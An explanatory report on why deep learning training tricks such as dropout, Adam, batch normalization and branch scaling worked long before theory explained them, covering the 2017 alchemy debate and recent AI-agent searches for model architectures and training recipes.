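| Derivable | No | The order of magnitude, 1/√d | The exponent, once someone has chosen what the updates should achieve |

Of the three tricks, branch scaling is the best example of one that can be derived from theory. Theory now gives a number that engineers can set before training a deep model, and using it has measurably reduced computation. There is no comparable number for batch normalization, and the formula for warmup length requires three trial runs first.

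The scaling factor can still be only partly derived from theory. The constant in front of 1/L and the base learning rate both come from tuning a small model. The exponent depends on whether the goal is diverse layers or the largest possible updates, and experiments have not settled which goal leads to better networks. The corresponding rules for width, from the same family of theories, have caused less disagreement.

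For ordinary depth, the theory also came after the practice. Batch normalization had been shrinking branches since 2015, and engineers were using multipliers of 0.1 to 0.3 in 2016, but the explanation came in 2020 and the first full rule for training in 2023. For looped networks, however, Wang, Li and colleagues derived the factor 1/N and published it together with the experiments that tested it.

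## What did the field gain and lose by using methods it could not explain?

Engineers used branch multipliers for four years and warmup for nine before anyone had a tested explanation. Dropout's first explanation was vague but partly right. Weight decay had a good explanation that stopped applying when networks changed. Adam was published with a faulty proof, and gated activations were published with no explanation.

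### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method that switches off each hidden unit (an activation between input and output) with probability one half for each training example. After training, the method keeps all units on and halves their outgoing weights to make up for the larger number of active units.

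| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| News stories (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The ImageNet result beat a record of 45.7%. Hinton and colleagues attributed the gains to reduced co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several particular others. Dropout makes those other units unreliable, so each unit has to learn something useful by itself. They compared this to a theory that sex helps evolution by breaking up sets of genes that only work together. They also described dropout as an efficient way to average a huge number of networks that share their weights.

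Their direct evidence that dropout reduced co-adaptation was a set of pictures showing the features learned by a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The features learned with dropout looked like simple pen strokes, and those learned without it were hard to interpret. They took this as confirmation, but they hadn't defined a measure of co-adaptation, as Ioffe and Szegedy hadn't defined one for internal covariate shift.

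Researchers later proposed other explanations of dropout. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) proved that in simple linear models dropout acts, to a first approximation, like a penalty on large weights, with the penalty adapted to each input feature. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists explanations based on averaging, Bayesian probability, weight penalties, artificial extra data and information theory.

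A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Suppose two activations, both equal to 1, feed an output that should be 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer, as do weights of 2 and 0. Dropout removes each activation half the time and doubles those that remain, which keeps the average output the same. With weights of 1 and 1, the output is 0, 2, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the average loss is 1. With weights of 2 and 0, the output is 0 or 4, and the average loss is 2. Dropout therefore favors the network that relies on both activations, which is close to what Hinton and colleagues had in mind.

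Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, showed that dropout regularizes through noise as well as through the penalty. The penalty comes from the average loss over all possible patterns of dropped units, but ordinary training draws one random pattern per example, which makes the steps noisy. The researchers separated the two effects by averaging each gradient over k patterns, which divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves the average loss, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. Language models trained this way did worse as k grew, and adding artificial noise to replace what was lost restored their results. At k = 32 the models still overfitted less than models without dropout, so the penalty helps too.

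Wei and colleagues then derived a formula for each effect and trained language models with these formulas instead of dropout. The results matched dropout's on three collections of text, for both Transformers and an older design. Few explanations in deep learning have passed such a direct test, in which reproducing the proposed causes gave the same benefit without dropout itself.

Dropout is now useful in far fewer settings. Large language models are usually trained on each text only once during pretraining, so they hardly overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a single pass through the data, did better without dropout on language modeling, grammar, question answering and natural language inference. Using dropout only early in training also made results worse. *STLM Engineering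 Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) found that dropout still helps language models of under 100 million parameters when data are scarce. It may also help these small models when data are plentiful, but the report found that the existing explanation for that benefit doesn't apply to language modeling.

Teaching has changed less. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still lists reduced co-adaptation first among dropout's effects. It also tells students to multiply the outputs at test time by p, the probability of dropping a unit. The correct factor is 1 − p, which equals p at the usual setting of 0.5, so the mistake has no effect there.

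### Weight decay, Adam and gated activations

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Neural network researchers were using it by the late 1980s. It resembles an older statistical method that penalizes large coefficients to make a fit less sensitive to noise in the data. In 1991, Anders Krogh and John Hertz showed that weight decay works similarly in simple networks.

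Batch normalization undermined this explanation. The length of a weight vector no longer affects the output, so shortening it can't make the network's function simpler. In 2017 Twan van Laarhoven pointed out that weight decay then acts on the effective learning rate instead. Let λ be the strength of the decay, so that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Gradient steps lengthen the vector and decay shortens it until the two balance. A step of length s, at right angles to a vector of length r, adds s² to r², and decay removes about 2ηλr². In balance, therefore,

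s/r = √(2ηλ),

which is also the angle, in radians, through which each step turns the vector. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the angle is 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees, however large the gradient is. Engineers who quadruple the decay double the turning speed. They may believe they are preventing overfitting when they are mostly adjusting the learning rate.

When Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, they argued that dividing each gradient by its typical size makes the steps insensitive to the gradient's scale, and they offered a proof that the method converges on convex (bowl-shaped) problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and constructed convex problems on which Adam fails. In one, a parameter x can move between −1 and 1, and the slope repeats the cycle 4, −1, −1. The average slope is positive, so x should go to −1. With step size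 η, plain gradient descent moves x by −4η, η and η, a total of −2η per cycle. Adam with a very short memory divides each slope by roughly its own size and moves x by about −η, η and η, so x drifts toward 1 instead. Adam with a longer memory fails on other problems of this kind.

People kept using Adam because real networks rarely behave like that example. Researchers still have not settled why it outperforms plain minibatch gradient descent on language models, and Simon and colleagues include the question in their 2026 list of open problems. In 2023, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam keeps its advantage with full-dataset gradients, so minibatch noise, a popular explanation, can't be the main cause.

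A gated activation replaces the simple nonlinear function in a layer with a product. One version, SwiGLU, computes two numbers, a and b, from the layer's input and returns b × a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). With b = 3, the result is 5.28 when a = 2 but only −0.72 when a = −2, so a controls how much of b gets through. Noam Shazeer compared several such gates in 2020, found that they improved Transformers of the same size, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". A version that simply multiplied a by b also beat the ungated layers, which suggests that the product matters more than the shape of the function applied to a. Many language models now use SwiGLU. Simon and colleagues mention gated functions only as something future simplified models might explain.

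### How long the explanations took

| Trick | In use from | First explanation | First explanation to survive tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Late 1980s | It prevents overfitting | The same, for simple networks (1991); another for normalized ones (2017) | A few years, then again after networks changed |
| Dropout | 2012 | It prevents co-adaptation | A penalty plus useful noise (2020) | 8 years |
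| Adam | 2014 | It adapts to the gradient's size | None for its lead in language models | 12 years so far |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | It stabilizes distributions | It permits larger steps (2018) | 3 years |
| Warmup | 2015 | The network changes too fast at first | It moves training to flatter regions (2024) | 9 years |
| Branch scaling | 2016 | None | It lets layers pass their input on (2020) | 4 years |
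| Gated activations | 2020 | None | None | 6 years so far |

These dates involve judgment. Someone who also wants to know why batch normalization improves accuracy on unseen data would leave its entry open. Dropout had a sound theory for linear models after one year. The four tricks with a single closed entry took an average of six years to explain, but that average excludes Adam, which has already gone unexplained for longer than any of them.

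The table also contains only successful tricks. Many others failed to replicate or went out of fashion, and researchers rarely study why an abandoned method once seemed to work. Suppose a team tries 20 useless changes once each, and chance moves a network's accuracy by about 0.2 points. The best of the 20 will typically appear to add almost 0.4 points. If the team publishes only that one, readers see a small, plausible improvement. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method's standing depends on many things besides its merit, including which tests the community treats as important.

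The table leaves out methods that did badly, so it can't show how often unexplained methods turn out to be worthless or whether they are usually safe to adopt.

### The alchemy dispute

At the machine learning conference NIPS in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize for a paper he had written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited alchemy with metallurgy, glassmaking and medicines, but its practitioners also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi didn't want to live in a society that ran its healthcare and public debate on such methods.

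The audience gave Rahimi a 40-second ovation, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), a news article copied on the blog Awesome Capital. In the article, Rahimi says his concern is "an entire field that's become a black box", which he distinguishes from the usual complaint that a single trained network can be one.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. He also considered the criticism dangerous. Neural networks had worked in many situations before their revival, he wrote, but researchers abandoned them for more than ten years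 in favor of methods with proofs, because nobody could guarantee that the networks' training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments, not more theorems. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and they regretted that Rahimi had left out a sentence of admiration for batch normalization. Rahimi asked LeCun for simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun agreed that these were good but doubted that neural networks would have many simple theorems of their own. He noted that physicists know the equations for three bodies attracting one another by gravity but still have no general formula for their paths.

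Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) accepts LeCun's point about practice but defends searching under the streetlight. Someone who needs the keys should look where they fell, but someone who wants a map of the area does well to start where it's light and work outward. Much of the later progress on warmup and branch scaling came this way, from cases simple enough to analyze, namely quadratic losses with two curvatures and networks with one-layer branches.

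Researchers disagreed about how much effort should go into understanding existing methods. LeCun worried that shifting too much effort away from new techniques would slow innovation. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind thought too little went into understanding, Awesome Capital reports, because a paper was more likely to get published for beating a benchmark than for showing how an algorithm works. The delays in the table fit Szepesvári's complaint better. Bjorck and colleagues needed only an ordinary image network and a matched learning rate to test what batch normalization contributes, and researchers could already have done that in 2015.

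### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Like Simon and colleagues, LeCun cites the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, which came before aerodynamics. The dates largely support LeCun, but they don't show how the inventors worked.

Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of how much work heat can do until 1824, and thermodynamics took shape around 1850. But Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had demonstrated in the previous century. Steam condensed in a cylinder and left a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere then pushed the piston down. James Watt improved the engine in the 1760s after measuring how much steam a small model consumed. He found that it wasted most of its steam on reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke.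 He had no theory of heat engines, but he had an explanation for one large loss, and he tested it by building an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

The Wright brothers relied even less on blind trial and error. George Cayley had described lift, drag and thrust as separate forces about a century before the brothers' 1903 flight, and Otto Lilienthal had published tables of lift. When their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced too little lift, the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes. They also concluded that the accepted coefficient of air pressure, 0.005, should be about 0.0033, so a wing designed with the old figure would produce only two thirds of the expected lift. Between 1902 and 1906, mathematicians worked out how airflow around a wing produces lift, and a practical theory for real wings followed during the First World War.

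In both cases, people built the machine before they had a theory they could have derived it from. But Watt and the Wrights ran the kind of controlled experiments that Recht and Rahimi asked for, and their machines worked because of those experiments. LeCun's history is a good reply to someone who wants a complete theory before anyone builds anything, but Recht and Rahimi had not asked for that.

### What it cost

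Rahimi's most vivid example of a cost was partly mistaken. He described a training run that failed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers, as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague then traced the failure to Adam's setting β₂, which the new procedure had rounded from 0.999 to 1. In a number format with steps of 1/256 just below 1, for example, rounding 0.999 down gives 0.996, which is usable, but rounding it to the nearest step gives 1. New gradients then get no weight, so Adam's average of their squares stays at zero, and Adam's bias correction divides it by 1 − 1 = 0. Recht called this a bug in the software rather than in the algorithm. He stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different regions of the loss.

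Later work supports the worry better than the anecdote did. Qiu and Yao (2025) explained a long-standing failure in which Transformers trained at low precision with flash attention, a fast way of computing one of their main operations, suddenly diverged. The rounding errors were biased in one direction, and similar patterns inside the network made them accumulate. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000.

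A second case is the slope of ReLU at zero, a setting that few people knew they were choosing. ReLU, a common function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has no definite slope at exactly zero, and software has to use some value there. *Numerical influence of relu0 on backpropagation* reports that with 32-bit numbers the choice changed the computed gradients about half the time, even though an exact zero should almost never occur. With 16-bit numbers it always changed them, and with 64-bit numbers the effect vanished. On ImageNet with plain minibatch gradient descent, accuracy was more than 10 points higher with a slope of 0 than with a slope of 1, though in only two runs. Batch normalization and Adam reduced the difference, so these two tricks can also hide such faults.

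Batch normalization also discarded information when minibatches were small. With two examples per minibatch in a fully connected layer, the mean lies halfway between the two values, and the standard deviation is half their distance. The values 2 and 8 therefore become −1 and 1, and so do 4.9 and 5.1, so the output shows only which value was larger. Image networks lose less because they also average over the positions in a picture, but the loss is still serious. In 2018 Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with two pictures per processor, and its error was 10.6 percentage points higher than with a method that normalizes each picture separately. Networks for large pictures or video often have to use such small minibatches because memory is limited.

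The method also leaks information between examples. Some networks learn from unlabeled pictures by predicting which of many altered pictures comes from the same original as a given one. If the network normalizes matching pictures in the same group, their shared average and variance can reveal the match, and the network learns to use that clue instead of learning about the pictures. Kaiming He and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 and solved it by shuffling the pictures between processors.

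People looking for these two failures in 2015 could have predicted them from the batch normalization formula, without a theory of why the method works. The formula makes each output depend on the other examples in the batch, and it uses an average that becomes unreliable when the batch is small.

Wrong explanations and superfluous parts also wasted effort. Ioffe and Szegedy blamed slow training on internal covariate shift, and others spent an unknown amount of time designing methods to reduce it. Awesome Capital reports that a leading translation system translated better and more efficiently after researchers removed most of its complicated parts. Its creators had added parts without knowing whether they helped. Ferenc Huszár, then at Twitter, described cases in which the central algorithm was flawed and the tricks around it produced all of the good results.

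Recht also argues that practitioners adjust their networks until the usual optimizers can train them, so a faster optimizer may do worse on those networks and look like a failure. Such dependence makes all established tricks, including bad ones, harder to replace.

### What it gained

The field would have lost a great deal if it had strictly demanded theory. If researchers had waited for a tested explanation of each trick, they would have started using batch normalization in 2018, dropout in 2020 and warmup in 2024, and they would still be waiting to use Adam on language models. The 2017 Transformer used Adam, warmup and dropout, all of which such a rule would have excluded at the time.

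This overstates the loss somewhat, because researchers would have found other methods, some of them easier to explain. But LeCun is right that practical importance attracts theorists, so the rule would also have slowed the explanations. Santurkar and colleagues studied batch normalization because most deep networks contained it, and people measured the sharpness of warmed-up networks because warmup had become routine.

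His example of the abandoned neural networks is weaker evidence, partly because he took part in that history and had reason to resent it. The lack of guarantees did count against neural networks, but computers were also slow, datasets were small, and rival methods often gave better results on the problems people could study at the time. The field would have lost some of that decade even without the demand for guarantees.

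The field would have kept nearly all of the gains even if it had required a few more experiments for each method. The results table in the 2015 batch normalization paper already partly separated the method's effect from that of the changes made with it. Two more runs, one at a matched low learning rate and one with artificial noise, would have taken only weeks and shown three years earlier that the paper's explanation was wrong. By contrast, requiring a full explanation of Adam and gated activations would have blocked useful methods for an unknown number of years.

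### The case for a theory in 2026

More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon and colleagues write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They concede that theory still plays little part in daily practice, but they offer five lines of evidence that a scientific theory is taking shape.

| Line of evidence | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that people can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear functions learn the strongest patterns first | No general method for deep nonlinear networks |
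| Limits of infinite size | In very wide networks, the scale of the output decides whether internal features change during training | Real networks are finite |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws; sharpness that hovers near 2/η | Theory can't yet predict the exponents |
| Theories of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training | Learning rates that carry over from narrow to wide networks | The base values still come from a search |
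| Behavior common to many systems | Image generators of different designs turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures | The degree of similarity depends on how one measures it |

The simplest solvable network gives an example of a result of the first kind. The network computes w₂w₁x, its two weights start equal, and training moves their product u = w₂w₁ toward a target s. With very small steps, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.04 when s = 4, but only at time 3.45 when s = 1. A network that has to learn both patterns therefore learns the stronger one, with the larger s, first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but no equation this short describes how they learn.

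Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning is hard to explain because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden. Biologists and economists have to infer the rules of the systems they study, but deep learning researchers write the rules themselves. If that's right, more experiments of the kind Recht wanted should help, since experimenters have unusually good access to the systems they study. However, people could also inspect the numbers behind the faults in rounding and in ReLU's slope, but they first had to suspect a problem.

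Much of the program also depends on an assumption that Simon and colleagues admit nobody has stated precisely or proved. They suppose that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather model on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves computation but usually reduces accuracy. They say a general benefit of finite size that people can't get any other way would refute the assumption.

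Some critics object that decades of theory have produced little. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had large, successful systems to measure, that many physicists and neuroscientists have joined the effort, and that most sciences took decades to form. These points make a theory more plausible but are little help in predicting when it will arrive. Others object that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole model soon, but they point out that theories of single parts already help. This is their strongest answer, because the rules for width and depth have saved engineers some tuning and computation.

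Some critics think that only a model's high-level behavior matters, or that what the field really needs is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs to study both behavior and data, but reply that it still needs a theory of training. For example, a theory of the patterns in language would not explain how a network learns them.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in the main advances, and that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand. The forecast about human experts dates from April 2026 and is the part of the answer most vulnerable to further progress in AI. The point about oversight doesn't depend on that forecast, since a theory only an AI system could follow would be of little use to a human overseer.

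Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including how far people can eliminate hyperparameters and what makes a good optimizer. If they are right about optimizers, an explanation of Adam's success could come as late as 2036, 22 years after its introduction.

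## What have AI systems found when set to design models and training recipes?

Most published AI-found designs are readable combinations of known parts, and a few came with a plausible explanation from the start. The gains from AI-found designs are usually small and often shrink on a new test.

The searches that produce AI-found designs mostly follow one loop. An agent, meaning a language model that can edit and run code, reads the earlier results and changes the training program. The program trains a small network for a few minutes and scores it on data kept out of training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the old code. People choose the goal, the data and the time limit.

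*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) used this loop with five-minute trials, about 100 in a row per run. Short trials make a long search practical, but they only roughly predict the results of longer training. When Wijaya trained 20 designs for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Such a loop can find a large improvement but will often pick the worse of two designs that perform similarly.

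### Autoresearch and a missing multiplier

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first employees, left an agent system he called autoresearch running for two days on a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Karpathy then applied all the kept changes to a larger model. His project nanochat tracks the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which took OpenAI 168 hours in 2019. The changes cut that time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

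One of the larger findings concerned attention, the operation a Transformer uses to select information from earlier text. For each token (a word or part of one), the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key for every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and a token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score. QK-norm normalizes the queries and keys before the comparison. Sebastian Raschka's *QK-Norm* describes it as a popular way to make training somewhat more stable. Karpathy's version had no multiplier after the normalization, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) relays Karpathy's diagnosis that this made attention too diffuse.

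A small calculation shows why. Suppose each query and key has 64 numbers, so that normalization gives both a length of √64 = 8. The usual formula divides their product by 8, which leaves a score of 8 times the cosine of the angle between them. If one relevant token has a cosine of 0.5 and 999 irrelevant ones have a cosine of 0, the relevant token gets very little of the attention unless something multiplies the scores:

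| Multiplier | Score of the relevant token | Its share of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 29% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% |

Without QK-norm, training could sharpen the attention by making the queries longer. Normalization cancels any change in length, as batch normalization does for weights, and a multiplier makes sharper attention possible again. This finding was therefore readable and largely explained as soon as the agent made it, unlike batch normalization in 2015. The finding isn't derivable, because the best multiplier still has to be found by trial and error.

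It also repaired an oversight. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking research, gu-log reports. Critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of automatic search methods, and some thought a standard tuning method would have found most of the changes faster. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. Both sides have a point, since an ordinary tuner can adjust an existing multiplier but can't add one that is missing. A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, after Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a speed-training project that people had built.

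Prime Intellect set agents to work on a similar speed contest, and they also found recipes made of many small adjustments. One recipe combined several variants of the Muon optimizer with separate learning rates for different kinds of layer and smaller starting values for the word embeddings. Each part is understandable, but only ablating each one can show which are necessary.

### Searching for new kinds of attention

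Ordinary attention keeps a key for every earlier token, so long texts take a lot of memory and compute. Linear attention compresses those tokens into a fixed-size memory, which takes less of both but loses information. People have designed many versions of linear attention, including DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory already holds instead of only adding to it.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, released in July 2025, reported that an AI system called ASI-ARCH had found 106 better network designs. The title referred to the program that beat the best human Go players, and the abstract referred to artificial superintelligence for AI research. The current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a plainer title and counts 105. ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of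 the designs beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 set a new best result under the team's own test conditions, and trained five at 1.3 billion.

The table compares average accuracy with DeltaNet's, in percentage points, at the largest size.

| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2, designed by people | +0.71 | −0.13 |
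| Average of the five finalists | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Best finalist | +1.52 | +0.25 |

Over all the benchmarks, the best finalist gained 0.97 points and Mamba2 gained 0.34, which is the basis for the paper's claim of nearly three times the improvement. On the new benchmarks, the best finalist gained only a quarter of a point. The search may have favored designs that suited its own benchmarks, or the new benchmarks may separate these designs less well, since Mamba2's advantage disappeared there too. The finalists also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't account for the finalists' extra computation.

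The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends information along several paths, some for nearby text and some for the whole text. In a common design, the paths' weights must add up to one, so giving a local path 0.9 leaves 0.1 for all the others. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, so a local path and a whole-text path can both be at 0.9. This mechanism is easy to follow. A language model that sorted the ideas in the top 105 designs by origin attributed 48.6% to human papers, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention.

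It is less clear why these designs work. ASI-ARCH infers what a component contributes by comparing similar designs from its own history, which takes less compute than a controlled ablation but can mix up the effects of different changes. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that the gains aren't limited to DeltaNet. When the system turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other families of network, accuracy rose by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

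The LessWrong post *ASI-ARCH does this hold up* calls the system a narrow search tool that needs a lot of compute. It objects to the superintelligence label but welcomes the designs as raw material for researchers. That assessment seems fair, especially since three quarters of the first candidates beat DeltaNet, which suggests that DeltaNet was an easy baseline to beat. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports 1,773 rounds and 105 successful architectures, but because these counts are identical to ASI-ARCH's, they suggest the same search rather than a replication.

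A search from October 2026 came closer to an explanation. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering, and let them propose changes to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. The winner among 63 trained candidates, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the usual memory matrix. The matrix's output depends on the query, while the vector contributes the same information to every query.

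Suppose the keys are single numbers, and the memory should return 11 for the key 1 and 9 for the key −1. A memory that only multiplies the key by some number M does best with M = 1, which is wrong by 10 both times. A memory that also adds a constant can return 10 + 1 and 10 − 1, which are exactly right. This constant is the intercept of a fitted line in statistics, and a paper by human researchers had already brought it to linear attention. The agents contributed the order of learning, in which the vector corrects its share of the error first and the matrix then fits what remains. A version that updated the matrix first had predicted text better than its predecessor but done worse at reasoning and retrieval, so an agent reversed the order.

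| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 → new design, 150 million parameters | The same, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% → 43.3% | 52.7% → 54.5% |
| Finding a planted fact in a long text | 25.8% → 29.8% | 66.9% → 67.3% |

The design still worked in a model nearly nine times the size, with no notable extra computation. During the search, its retrieval score rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on a quick test of whether the model predicted the right answer when given the correct text so far. But that 21-point gain fell to 4 points on the full test, which made the model write the answer itself, and to 0.4 points in the larger model.

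Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two kinds of design work in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange known kinds of layer in tiny networks, and the researchers enlarged the best arrangements. At a billion parameters, one pure Transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% over Meta's Llama 3.2, and one hybrid with Mamba layers by 3.8%. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training programs. Their mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tasks, and one agent beat the best published score on a benchmark based on Karpathy's loop. People can read an arrangement of known layers, and these arrangements kept their advantage when enlarged, but the scores don't show why one order of layers works better than another.

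### Why the best of many trials looks too good

A search that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck, as a team does when it tries 20 useless changes and publishes only the best result. This inflates the winner's score even when some of the designs are real improvements.

Suppose 150 designs have true gains that vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The best observed gain will typically be about 3.7 points. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so on average half of the winner's gain is too, and the winner should gain about 1.9 points in a new test. The smaller the true differences among the designs, the larger the share of the winner's gain that disappears in the new test.

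A keep-or-discard loop has the same problem at each step. If a useless change has a one in 40 chance of appearing to help, 700 useless changes will produce about 17 or 18 apparent improvements, close to the number that Karpathy's agent kept. The count is therefore weak evidence that the changes help. The 11% speed-up on a larger model is much better evidence because the loop had not selected for it, but it is evidence for the 20 changes together, not for each one.

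The remedy is to choose designs using one dataset and report their results on another. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) did this in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* on 17 tasks, including classifying heartbeats and segmenting images from telescopes. Their pipeline chose designs by validation scores, without access to the test scores, and still beat the published competitors on 11 tasks.

The search in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) had much less protection against overfitting to its validation set, which held only about 150 videos. Two language-model agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashboard videos. The paper's headline result is an average precision of 0.9245, where 1 is perfect. But its comparison of search methods lists the agents' best score as 0.9852 after only 50 experiments, counted from the last bug fix, and 0.9901 after 500. These figures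 cannot all be correct if 0.9245 is the highest score on the same measure. Until someone explains the discrepancy, none of them is a safe estimate of how well the system detects collisions.

The same comparison gives no sign that the agents chose better experiments as results came in. When Li shuffled their experiments into a random order, the best score after 50 experiments was 0.9876, slightly higher than in the order the agents had chosen. The agents did propose a better pool of designs than random generation, which reached 0.9648. Over the full campaign, most of the improvement came from fixing bugs.

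### Was it the architecture or the recipe?

Agents can usually change both the architecture and the training recipe, so people can't tell from a better score which change mattered. To separate the two effects, Wijaya ran a second agent that could adjust only settings such as learning rates and schedules. Wijaya also ran a third search that sampled architectures at random, and used an unchanged network as the baseline.

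On English text, tuning alone lowered the error by 0.006 bits per byte, and the unrestricted agent lowered it by 0.030, so architecture accounted for 81% of the gain. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, tuning alone lowered the error by 0.015 and the unrestricted agent by only 0.010. The unrestricted agent had the same number of trials and probably used many of them on architectures that didn't help. On proteins, the differences were too small to support a conclusion.

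The agents arrived at different networks for molecules, proteins and text. To test whether each kind of data needs its own design, Wijaya applied each of the 41 changes to the other two kinds, and every one transferred with less than 1% degradation. The designs therefore seem to differ because of the path each search happened to take. But the total gain was only about 2 to 3% on text and molecules, so a loss just under 1% would cancel a good part of it. The networks had about 8.6 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

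Gated layers, the same family whose success Shazeer had attributed to "divine benevolence," were among the changes that helped everywhere. An AI-found design can thus be hard to explain because it reuses human tricks that people don't fully understand.

Li instead broke down the variation in scores statistically and found that architecture explained 94% of it. The main architectural choice was which pretrained network to use for processing the video. All of the 100 best experiments used one trained on video, and 92 of the 100 worst used one trained on still images. This makes sense because collisions involve motion. The 94% figure depends heavily on how many poor choices the agents tried, so it can't show what produced the final improvements among the best experiments. On a second collision dataset, a different network performed best.

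Jeong and colleagues ran separate controls and also attributed their gains mainly to architecture. Liu and colleagues trained all their candidates with the same optimizer settings, which rules out a better recipe as the source of the gain. But the older design might catch up if it were trained with settings chosen for it. The first comparison of LeNet with and without batch normalization was misleading for the same reason.

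### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem about supervision. A small language model labels examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from these labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

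where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one with 79.4% has recovered 0.97. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 by spending seven days tuning four known methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

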